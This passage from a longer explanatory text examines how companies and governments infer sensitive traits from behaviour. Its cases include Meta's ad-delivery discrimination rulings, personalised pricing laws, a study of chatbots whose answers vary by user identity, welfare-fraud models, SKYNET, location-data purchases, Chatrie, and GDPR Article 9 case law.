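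Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the users who see a housing advert with the audience eligible to see it. For example, if women are 50% of the eligible audience but 35% of the viewers, the system should narrow the gap. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* records that the parties agreed compliance targets in January 2023 and that an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, had issued five reports on them by the end of 2024. This remedy is well suited to an optimising algorithm because it checks who sees the adverts instead of which data the algorithm receives.

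In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on grounds of gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights organisation, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute found that Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and corrected this.

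Outsiders can't inspect Meta's algorithm, but Global Witness could examine who had seen job adverts. EU law shifts the burden of proof once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Meta had not shown that its algorithm did not discriminate, and this counted against the company.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025), it found that the system treats users differently by gender and that this amounts to indirect sex discrimination. The watchdog gave Meta three months to report how it would make job adverts non-discriminatory. A fuller copy of the story on LexisNexis quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Neither the Dutch nor the French body can fine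 the company.

Men may really click more often on adverts for mechanic jobs, which is a reasonable explanation for some of the imbalance, and a platform could argue that it only follows its users' interests. But as the bell curves show, selecting only the users with the highest scores can turn a modest average difference into a very uneven audience. A woman who wants to be a mechanic may then never see the advert, so she can't respond to it.

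*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses a related case that the Dutch institute considered in 2023. The dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm gave people with darker skin or a non-Dutch background fewer chances to match, because it learned from other users' choices. The institute decided that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm. On this view, a company can't excuse unequal treatment merely by pointing to its users' preferences.

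### Prices for one customer

A shop can also use behaviour to estimate how much each customer would pay. Suppose a product costs the shop $3, and half the customers would pay up to $4 and the other half up to $6. With a single price, the shop earns most by charging $6, which gives an average profit of $1.50 per customer, but half the customers don't buy the product. With personal prices of $4 and $6, everyone buys it and the average profit is $2.

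The best argument for personalised prices assumes that the people who would pay more can afford to. But someone without a car may accept a high price because the next shop is too far away. Pricing software that learns this from purchases could charge poorer people more. Discrimination law would often not apply, because income is not a protected characteristic under the EU directives or the main US federal laws.

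A Maryland law in force since 1 October 2026 prohibits food retailers and delivery services from using "dynamic pricing" to charge more for certain food, unless the customer consents or another exception applies (Inside Privacy, *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing*, 2026). The law defines dynamic pricing as a personalised price based on a consumer's personal data, whether the seller collected or bought the data, although the term often refers to prices that change with demand (DLA Piper, 2026). The state's attorney general can sue, and penalties reach $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for repeat offenders.

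The main prohibition does not depend on group membership, so it can cover charging someone more because of their estimated income or because they can reach few other shops. Separate provisions restrict the use of data about protected groups.

Governor Wes Moore argued for the Maryland law on the grounds that two people in the same shop could pay different prices for the same item without knowing it (The Washington Times, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Maryland Enacts Food Sector Personalized Pricing Law* notes that it is unclear how widely grocers had adopted such pricing, and that legislators added exceptions to protect standard commercial practices.

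Those exceptions matter because a discount for some customers can have the same effect as a surcharge for others. If a shop raises a price from $4 to $5 and sends selected customers a $1 voucher, everyone else pays $1 more than those customers. A ban on personalised surcharges therefore achieves little if personalised vouchers remain lawful.

### Whom a debt collector pursues

Debt collectors use estimates to decide whom to pursue. After examining a sample of agencies, the Dutch data-protection authority warned in October 2026 of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports that agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for debtors' contact and bank details, business information and social media activity. According to Drimble's *Incassobureaus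 zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026), the systems use a person's place of residence, credit score and payment history to work out whom staff should contact first.

Place of residence could obviously act as a proxy for ethnicity, as it did in Dupnitsa. It is less clear who a biased ranking would harm, because people near the top face calls and demands sooner, while people near the bottom may hear from the agency only after interest and fees have accumulated. The authority warned of possible risks, and ANP's report includes no finding by the authority that any agency had discriminated.

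The authority wants an employee who is accountable for the outcome to take part in every important decision. This would help debtors contest mistakes, but it may not correct a biased ranking, because an employee can take part in every call and still follow the order on the screen. The Dutch government had already acknowledged risks from AI in debt collection in an answer to parliament in the 2023–24 session. It pointed to the EU's AI Act and the GDPR, whose limits on profiling and automated decisions also apply here.

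### Chatbots whose answers vary with the user

A chatbot can give people different answers to the same question because of what they wrote earlier. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had stated their gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a new question, as though from the same user, and recorded the answers of two open models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers should not have depended on who was asking. For example, a doctor had confirmed that advice on whether a symptom needs medical attention should be the same for everyone.

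Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and white users on just under half of the medical questions. Both models suggested lower salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications, and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for a benefit. They were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. Not all of the differences disadvantaged non-white users or women. Both models were generally more likely to advise non-white users than white users to see a doctor, and Llama 3 suggested higher salaries to women than to men.

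Most of these differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. The average differences by gender and ethnicity on the yes-or-no questions were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would move a 50% chance of "yes" to at most about 52.5%. With thousands of conversations per question, even small differences can be statistically significant. The researchers also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where answers are easiest to change.

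The experiment doesn't separate style from content, although the study's title attributes the differences to how people talk. Some users may have stated their identity, and others may have raised topics that are more common in their group. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topics affected chatbots' advice more than the user's identity did. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the effect of ethnicity could also be an effect of region.

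Small differences can still matter if a company applies the same model to many people. An employer that used a model to draft every salary offer could create a pay gap of a few hundred dollars between ethnic groups across its whole payroll without ever asking the model about ethnicity. A manager reading one offer at a time would be unlikely to notice the gap.

### Testing for bias without knowing who is in each group

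Finding such a gap requires data on people's ethnicity, which privacy rules discourage companies from holding. The Dutch data-protection authority faced this conflict in 2026 over the software that the tax office uses to select tax returns for checks. Monterie (2026), in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*, reports that the authority allowed the office to test the software with special category data in exceptional cases. The office must already hold the data lawfully, the use must be strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and the arrangement is temporary.

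The authority also ruled out correcting bias by simply adding the protected characteristic to the software as a factor, and noted that corrections can make a system less accurate. Its letter covers only the tax office, so banks and employers can't rely on it. Even if they could, a company that has never collected ethnicity data would have none to test with.

The alternative is to estimate each person's group. Meta's system for housing adverts does this, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, which refers to differences in "estimated race/ethnicity". But errors in the estimates can hide bias. The table shows this effect for the lender, whose true approval rates are 60% for group A and 90% for group B. It assumes that the auditor's guesses are equally accurate for both groups and that the errors are unrelated to the lender's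 decisions.

| Group A's share of applicants | Correct guesses | Measured approval, group A | Measured approval, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 75% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 90% | 75% | 89.6% | 0.84 |

The lender fails the four-fifths test when the auditor knows everyone's group, but passes when the auditor has to guess and gets a quarter of the guesses wrong. Small minorities are the hardest to protect with this method. If only a tenth of applicants belong to group A, the lender passes even when 90% of the guesses are right, because half of the people the auditor places in group A actually belong to group B.

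An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the table's second row, the measured gap of 15 percentage points is half the true gap, so doubling it gives the true gap. But to learn the error rates, the auditor needs some people whose group is known, such as volunteers who have stated their ethnicity.

The correction also fails if the errors depend on the behaviour that the lender uses. If the lender decided by night-time activity and an auditor guessed people's groups from that activity alone, the auditor would find that the lender refused everyone in "group A" and approved everyone in "group B", which greatly exaggerates the bias. The auditor therefore needs to know what data the estimates were based on as well as how accurate they are.

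### When an estimate helps the person

Despite these errors, estimating a protected characteristic can help the people who have it. American lenders must collect information on race for most mortgages but generally may not ask for it on other consumer loans. To test those loans for discrimination, analysts often estimate an applicant's race from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Analysts need these estimates only for the test, so the lender can keep them out of its decisions.

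Such a test can also lead to a better rule. Suppose the lender checks the repayment history of applicants who are active at night, instead of refusing them all, and approves 40% of them in each group. Overall approval rises to 76% for group A and 94% for group B, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 0.67 to 0.81. If these new borrowers repay as reliably as the others, the lender also gains customers.

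Uncertain estimates can also be useful in health support, because an unnecessary offer of help usually does little harm. A counselling service could therefore write to everyone a model flags, even if only 27% of them have the condition, as in the earlier example.

The service still has to be careful about what it sends, because anyone else who opens a letter that mentions depression will learn what the model inferred. A general offer of counselling avoids this.

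Rules against discriminatory targeting can also prevent helpful targeting. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta may not give housing advertisers targeting options that directly relate to disability. This makes it harder for a landlord to exclude disabled tenants, but also harder for a housing association to advertise a wheelchair-accessible flat to them.

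## How governments use inferred states

A government's mistaken inferences are harder to escape than a shop's and can do more harm. A customer who distrusts a shop can pay cash or go elsewhere, and a shop that misjudges her can usually do no worse than refuse her something or overcharge her. A government can make people hand over data, for instance as a condition of receiving benefits, and they may have to emigrate to opt out. It can also act on an estimate by stopping someone's income, detaining them or, in war, killing them. Officials often keep their methods secret so that offenders can't evade them, but secrecy also stops innocent people from finding and correcting errors.

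Governments also tend to look for things much rarer than pregnancy, so even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and its training data and published an analysis with Wired in 2023. The model, trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch, past relationships and caseworkers' notes. Officials could investigate people with high scores, go through their bank statements and stop their benefits.

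Rotterdam's model scored a list of features and did not process events in order. Being young, female, a parent or less than fluent in Dutch raised a person's score. The labels didn't separate fraud from honest mistakes, and they covered only people whom the city had already investigated, so the model could learn the habits of past investigators as well as signs of rule-breaking. The city saw the scores as a way to direct a limited number of checks. It stopped using them in 2021, after its auditor warned of biased outcomes.

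In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of benefits. The tax office's model for selecting applications to check had used lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which the data-protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Strict repayment rules and officials who ignored parents' objections also caused much of the harm.

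The national government also had a broader system called System Risk Indication (SyRI). It could combine 17 categories of data from different agencies, including work, tax, property, debts and benefits. It replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model and reported people who might be worth investigating. Municipalities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. As far as is publicly known, SyRI looked for suspicious combinations of records and did not track anyone's behaviour over time.

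In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but found that the law had too few safeguards to strike a fair balance between privacy and fraud detection. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it, so neither the court nor the people flagged could check how it worked or whether it disadvantaged poor or immigrant residents. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

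The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. De Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that the system had not yet uncovered any fraud. The judgment does not prohibit all data linking, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law that allows named partnerships of agencies to share and analyse personal data to fight crime and fraud.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with a large Muslim population, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines officials' reports with records from checkpoints, cameras, phones, vehicles, petrol stations and electricity meters. Human Rights Watch described the platform in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), after reverse-engineering the phone app that officials use to send it data and receive its instructions.

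The app listed 36 types of people for officials to look into, including those who seldom talked to their neighbours, avoided using their front door or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The platform also sent officials to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity. The officials then had to enter an explanation, such as renovation work or a new appliance.

The rules visible in the app are mostly simple conditions, although Chinese authorities have presented the platform as predictive policing based on big data. One rule, for example, is to investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. Some rules depend on departures from the norm, as Target's did, but nothing in the app resembles a hidden Markov model. Human Rights Watch examined only the app, not the central system, so the platform may also use more complex methods.

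In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged about 24,400 people in southern Xinjiang, according to an internal bulletin in the *China Cables*, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent more than 15,600 of them, nearly two in three, to what they called education and training, and held about 700 more in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. One was a woman with a sister abroad, whom the platform had flagged for links to a "sensitive" country because she had received four calls from a foreign number.

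The woman did receive the calls, so the flag was probably correct on its own terms, which makes it hard to give an error rate for such a system. But the authorities never showed that lawful behaviour such as receiving these calls or using a lot of electricity helps predict whether someone is planning violence.

The Chinese government justifies its policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism and extremism, and said in December 2019 that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Most public evidence about the platform dates from 2016 to 2019, so it is unclear how police use it today.

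### SKYNET and the search for couriers

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. It is known from internal 2012 slides that The Intercept published in 2015. The records contained metadata from about 55 million phones, such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what anyone said.

The analysts turned each phone's record into about 80 features describing travel, contacts and daily habits, including how often the user changed SIM cards, whether the phone only received calls, and overnight trips. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then scored how closely each phone resembled those of known couriers. Some features summarised sequences, such as journeys between particular cities, but the classifier took only the finished features as input and did not model states that begin or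 end.

The analysts had only seven known couriers. They trained the model on six, tested whether it could find the seventh, and compared the results with a random sample of 100,000 other phones. With the threshold set to miss half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones, and a later version reduced this to 0.008%. Even at the lower rate, the model would wrongly flag about 4,400 of 55 million phones. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, about one flag in ten would be correct. The estimated share of couriers missed is also extremely uncertain, because it is based on seven people who may not resemble undiscovered couriers.

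Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and he denies belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter who covers militants travels to the same places as a courier and calls some of the same people. The two can look alike on these features, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily distinguish them.

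The SKYNET slides describe preliminary results and don't show that anyone used a score to choose the target of a strike. They therefore don't support the suggestion, in a widely read 2016 Ars Technica article, that SKYNET might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, but a federal judge dismissed his claims the next year because his appearance in the slides did not plausibly show that he was on a list of people to be killed. The government has not disclosed whether SKYNET or a successor still runs, so outsiders can't assess its errors or its results.

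### US agencies' purchases of location data

American agencies have bought location data from the online advertising industry. Cox (2026) reports in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) obtained data on people's movements this way, and that the data often comes from ordinary apps such as games, dating services and fitness trackers.

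In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch describes two ways brokers get phone location data. A broker may pay an app's developer to include code that sends the broker the phone's location. Or it may take part in the automated auctions for advertising space, which send the phone's details to many bidders, and keep the data even if it doesn't win. Records usually include an advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Venntel, a broker that supplied several agencies, advertised data on more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day.

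An analyst using a tool called Locate X can draw a boundary on a map, list every phone that was inside it during a chosen period, and see where those phones were before and afterwards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a similar tool, Webloc. These tools search stored location sequences, and no public evidence shows that they estimate hidden states with a model. Venntel promised that its data could reveal a "pattern of life", but this seems to mean that a person can infer a home and a workplace from where a phone spends its nights and weekdays.

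Tracing what agencies did with the results is difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that such data had helped lead to an arrest over a drug tunnel beneath a closed restaurant in Arizona, but police records mentioned only a traffic stop. Resch notes that the published terms for Locate X forbid users to cite the data in court documents or base a warrant on it. Public records also don't show how often agents attribute a phone to the wrong person.

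The known failures are in how agencies controlled the data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had not followed the department's privacy policies before buying and using location data (DHS OIG, 2023). Audit logs recorded more than 55,000 queries by CBP and 16,000 by ICE, according to Resch, and one CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

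The agencies and their suppliers have argued that phone users agreed to the collection and that an advertising ID is not a name. CBP said it had ended its contract after the 2023 financial year, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data. But in September 2025 it bought Webloc and a social media monitoring tool for $2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026). Resch puts the contract at $2.3 million. A leaked document that Techdirt discussed in July 2026 lists smartphone location data among the tools available across ICE.

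ICE may want more than location data. In January 2026 it asked companies what personal, financial, location and health data they could supply. SC Media's *ICE seeks ad tech data for investigations, raises privacy concerns* notes that this was market research, not an offer to buy. In March, about 70 members of Congress called for a new investigation of ICE's data purchases.

### When American police need a warrant

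The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that obtaining bank records or a list of dialled phone numbers is not a search, because the customer has voluntarily given the information to a company. Under this third-party doctrine, most of the behavioural records described in earlier sections would have little constitutional protection.

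*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created an exception. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they give a detailed picture of a person's life, and that people don't really choose to share them, because a phone creates them automatically and is close to indispensable.

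Two months later, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to electricity use. The city of Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity supply, had fitted homes with meters that recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and residents could not refuse them. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting these readings was a search, because they reveal what happens inside a home and residents had not shared them voluntarily. But it found the search reasonable even without a warrant, because the city wanted to modernise its grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave police easier access to them. The ruling therefore depends on the city's purpose, although the same readings would show police when a home is empty.

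The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a geofence warrant, which asks a company to find every phone near a place at a certain time. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police asked Google for location records from within 150 metres of the bank. The search had three steps:

1. Google supplied the movements of 19 unnamed users who had been in the area during a one-hour period.
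2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including outside the area.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

Records for three of the nine users showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital, so the search exposed private movements before any user had been identified by name.

On 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveal little, since one stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went. That is a fair statistical point, but the majority replied that some visits, such as one to an abortion clinic, are private in themselves, and that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much the police learn. It added that officers could choose which two hours to examine from a complete record. Google's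 records were more precise than Carpenter's, with about 720 locations a day compared with 101.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. He considered the records Chatrie's own property, because Google called them the user's information in its terms and let him edit, export or delete them. Justice Alito, in dissent, argued that the decision would unsettle the law without helping Chatrie, since the police had relied on a warrant in good faith.

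The court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid. The evidence may be admissible even if the warrant was defective. Google has stored these records on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants. The ruling therefore matters most for other companies' location records.

### Can a government buy what it would need a warrant to demand?

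Neither Carpenter nor Chatrie settles whether agencies may buy location data without a warrant, because in both cases police compelled a company to hand it over. Resch found no court that had directly decided the question.

The argument for purchases is that the Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. A broker collects data for its own reasons and sells it willingly, so an agency that buys it does only what an advertiser could do. *Laundering Data* (Rahbar, 2022) explains that the amendment does not regulate open-market transactions, but concludes that these purchases violate *Carpenter*. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He writes in a summary of his own essay, reproduced in *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment* (pogowasright.org, 2021), that the government may buy location data without a warrant.

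ICE has relied on a narrower argument. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the argument in an internal memo is that purchased data differs from the records in Carpenter because it carries advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This argument is the weakest because a phone's movements can reveal who owns it. Resch recounts the US Federal Trade Commission's allegation that a Catholic priest had to resign after a group bought data from his phone and used it to track him.

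The claim that users agreed to the collection has also become harder to defend. In Chatrie, the Supreme Court refused to find that people had shared their movements merely because they had turned on a feature that Google hadn't properly explained. Consent is probably even less informed when someone lets a weather app use their location and the data is then sold to the border police.

The remaining issue is the broker's willingness to sell. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Resch quotes, compares a purchase to police paying a landlord for a key to a tenant's home. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord can't consent to a search of the home. But unlike a landlord, who doesn't own the tenant's belongings, a broker has at least some rights in its copy of the data. The comparison therefore works only if the phone's owner keeps a protected interest in that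 copy. Gorsuch's approach may not establish that interest, because advertising companies seldom promise people the control that Google gave its users. The majority's approach is more promising, since Carpenter protected records that customers neither controlled nor knew about.

*Government Purchases of Sensitive Private Data* (2021) argues that this is not an open market, because vendors restrict access to their tracking services, require customers to keep them secret and charge more than most individuals could pay. The essay compares the purchases with *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to scan a home with a heat-sensing camera, even though a private citizen could in theory have used one. This argument would be weaker if anyone could buy detailed location histories cheaply.

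Sobel (2023) argues in *End-Running Warrants* that the main difficulty is whether a private company's collection and sale of data can count as government action, which is overlooked if we ask only whether people reasonably expect privacy. An agency that orders data to its own specification looks more responsible for the collection than one that buys an existing product. *Chatrie* considerably strengthens the case against warrantless purchases, but it doesn't resolve whether the company's conduct counts as government action.

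Courts may take a long time to resolve this question, partly because people rarely learn of a purchase, and a defendant can't challenge data that the prosecution never mentions. Congress could act sooner. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require court approval for such purchases, but it did not become law. Supporters then tried to attach a similar rule to the renewal of Section 702, a foreign surveillance law. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 without the new rule, although collection already approved under it can probably continue until about March 2027.

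Agencies are also using data other than location. Cox reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial habits and have local police stop people who are not suspected of any particular crime. Bank records still fall under the third-party doctrine, even though a model such as Revolut's can extract far more from them than anyone could in the 1970s. Paleka and colleagues found that AI agents have also made it much cheaper to investigate individuals.

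The public knows more about the data that intelligence agencies buy than about the data that federal law enforcement buys. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data, with figures on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement, whose purchases can lead directly to an arrest or a deportation.

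## How data-protection law treats inferred sensitive data

Constitutional limits apply to the state, but data-protection law also covers companies. In the EU, a shop that records a customer's purchases holds personal data about her and must follow the GDPR. If those purchases suggest that she is pregnant, the shop may also hold health data, which the GDPR protects much more strictly. The main legal dispute is whether the purchase records count as health data as soon as someone *could* infer the pregnancy from them, or only once someone has.

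### What Article 9 prohibits

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade-union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. Storing data counts as processing it.

The ban on processing special category data has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care, legal claims and research. For ordinary data, a company can often rely on its contract with the customer, or on its own "legitimate interests" if the customer's interests don't outweigh them. Neither is enough for special category data. A shop can therefore keep a record of lotion purchases to handle returns without the customer's consent, but if that record counts as health data, the shop will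 usually need explicit consent.

### Three judgments on indirect disclosure

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly three times. In the first case, C-184/20 (2022), the head of a Lithuanian environmental organisation that received public money had refused to file a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission would have published parts of it online, including the name of his spouse or partner. A partner's name often shows whether someone is gay or straight, although names are not on Article 9's list. The court held that publishing data liable to reveal sexual orientation indirectly counts as processing special category data. It also declined to give data on health and sex life weaker protection just because Article 9 uses "concerning" for them instead of "revealing".

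C-252/21 (2023) concerned Meta, which collected data on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from doing this without users' consent. The court held that if a user visits a site related to a special category, such as a dating site for gay people, collecting and linking data about that visit falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal information in that category. This applies even if the user did not register or order anything, the information is incorrect, or the company was not trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's prohibition applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

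In C-21/23 (2024), a German pharmacist sued a competitor who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon without asking buyers for explicit consent to process health data. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had considered any conclusion about the buyer's health too hypothetical, since people also buy medicines for others or just in case. The court disagreed and held that the order details are health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer.

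### How probable does an inference have to be?

The easiest case is when a company has already inferred a sensitive trait. A pregnancy score attached to a customer's ID number is information about her health, even if the purchases used to calculate it seem harmless. EU data-protection authorities took a similar view in their 2020 guidelines on social media targeting. Under those guidelines, a platform that groups users by presumed religion or politics is processing special category data, even if it puts them in the wrong groups.

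Austria's postal company used demographic data to estimate which political party people favoured. Austrian courts treated the estimates as special category data. One man, offended by the party assigned to him, sued for compensation. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle someone to compensation, but that a claimant who has suffered harm doesn't have to show that it was serious.

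The raw record is harder to classify. In all three Article 9 cases, an ordinary person could have inferred the sensitive trait from one entry, using common knowledge about marriages, websites or medicines, and none of the cases concerned a statistical pattern that only a model can find. In the 2024 judgment, the court accepted "a certain degree of probability" without giving a figure.

A minimum probability would not work well as a test. In the earlier example, buying unscented lotion raised a customer's probability of pregnancy from 2% to 11%, so a threshold of 50% would leave her purchase unprotected. But the shop can also infer that she is 89% likely not to be pregnant, which is information about her health too. A threshold applied in both directions would cover every customer, including those the shop knows nothing about. A better test might be how far the record changes the probability.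 Buying the lotion multiplies the odds of pregnancy by six, so it might well count as sensitive under this test, as would a great many other ordinary purchases.

A court could instead distinguish medicine from lotion by purpose. A medicine is meant to treat a condition that someone probably has, but people can buy lotion without anyone having a condition. This limit would be sensible, but the court has not adopted it.

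The rule about mixed data could apply even more widely. Revolut's PRAGMA model takes up to 6,500 events per customer as input. If one event in 1,000 were sensitive, and events were independent, more than 99% of records of that length would contain at least one sensitive event. Revolut could avoid this problem if merchant categories let it pick out payments to clinics or churches. It could not do the same with an embedding, because nobody can identify which number in it came from a clinic payment.

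Regulators have applied Article 9 to uncertain inferences. Norway's data-protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The authority considered having the app a strong enough indication that someone is gay for Article 9 to apply, even though it isn't proof. According to netzpolitik.org's topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*, a Microsoft subsidiary must now pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data.

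### Seeing, correcting and contesting an inference

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The EU Court of Justice held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate. An opinion about someone can therefore be personal data, and a score that a company gives someone should be too. Researchers studying ChatGPT's saved notes relied on Article 15 requests. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that Uber drivers have also used them to defend their rights at work.

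Article 16 of the GDPR allows people to have inaccurate data corrected, but this is harder with an inference than with a recorded fact, such as a purchase the customer didn't make. Suppose a shop gives 100 customers an 11% chance of being pregnant, and 11 of them are. The estimates are accurate as a group, so none of the other 89 can show that her 11% was wrong when the shop calculated it. A woman among them can tell the shop that she isn't pregnant, but then she discloses what she may have wanted to keep private. Her right to object is more useful if the shop uses the score for direct marketing, because the shop must then stop when she objects, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

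Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on special category data.

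In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated the probability that someone would repay and left the decision to the lender. The court reasoned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, nobody could give the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the agency produced the score. By the same reasoning, a company that sells depression scores to employers could be making decisions about job applicants. The court did not define how strongly the buyer must rely on the score, and a score that only determines which coupons someone receives would rarely affect them significantly enough for the rule to apply.

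In a case decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her creditworthiness as too low. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had actually used her data to reach that result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the agency could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

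The customer in the earlier example showed a signal in five weeks out of eight. For her, such an explanation might be that four weeks would have given a probability of 38% instead of 70%. This is easy to understand, and she could check the five weeks against her receipts. But such an explanation may not reveal that a behaviour is a proxy for a sensitive trait. For example, a lender could truthfully tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her phone had shown less activity at night, and she would still not know that night-time activity is four times as common in her ethnic group.

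### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission came close to proposing a much narrower Article 9 of the GDPR. The change appeared in a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses the draft alongside the current law. For health, beliefs and most other categories, Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" the sensitive attribute "in relation to a specific data subject". Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* also says this would narrow the GDPR's protection.

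Under that wording, the Lithuanian partner's name and the pharmacy orders would probably have been ordinary personal data. The status of a stored pregnancy score would have been debatable, because the score is explicitly about pregnancy but only estimates whether the person is pregnant.

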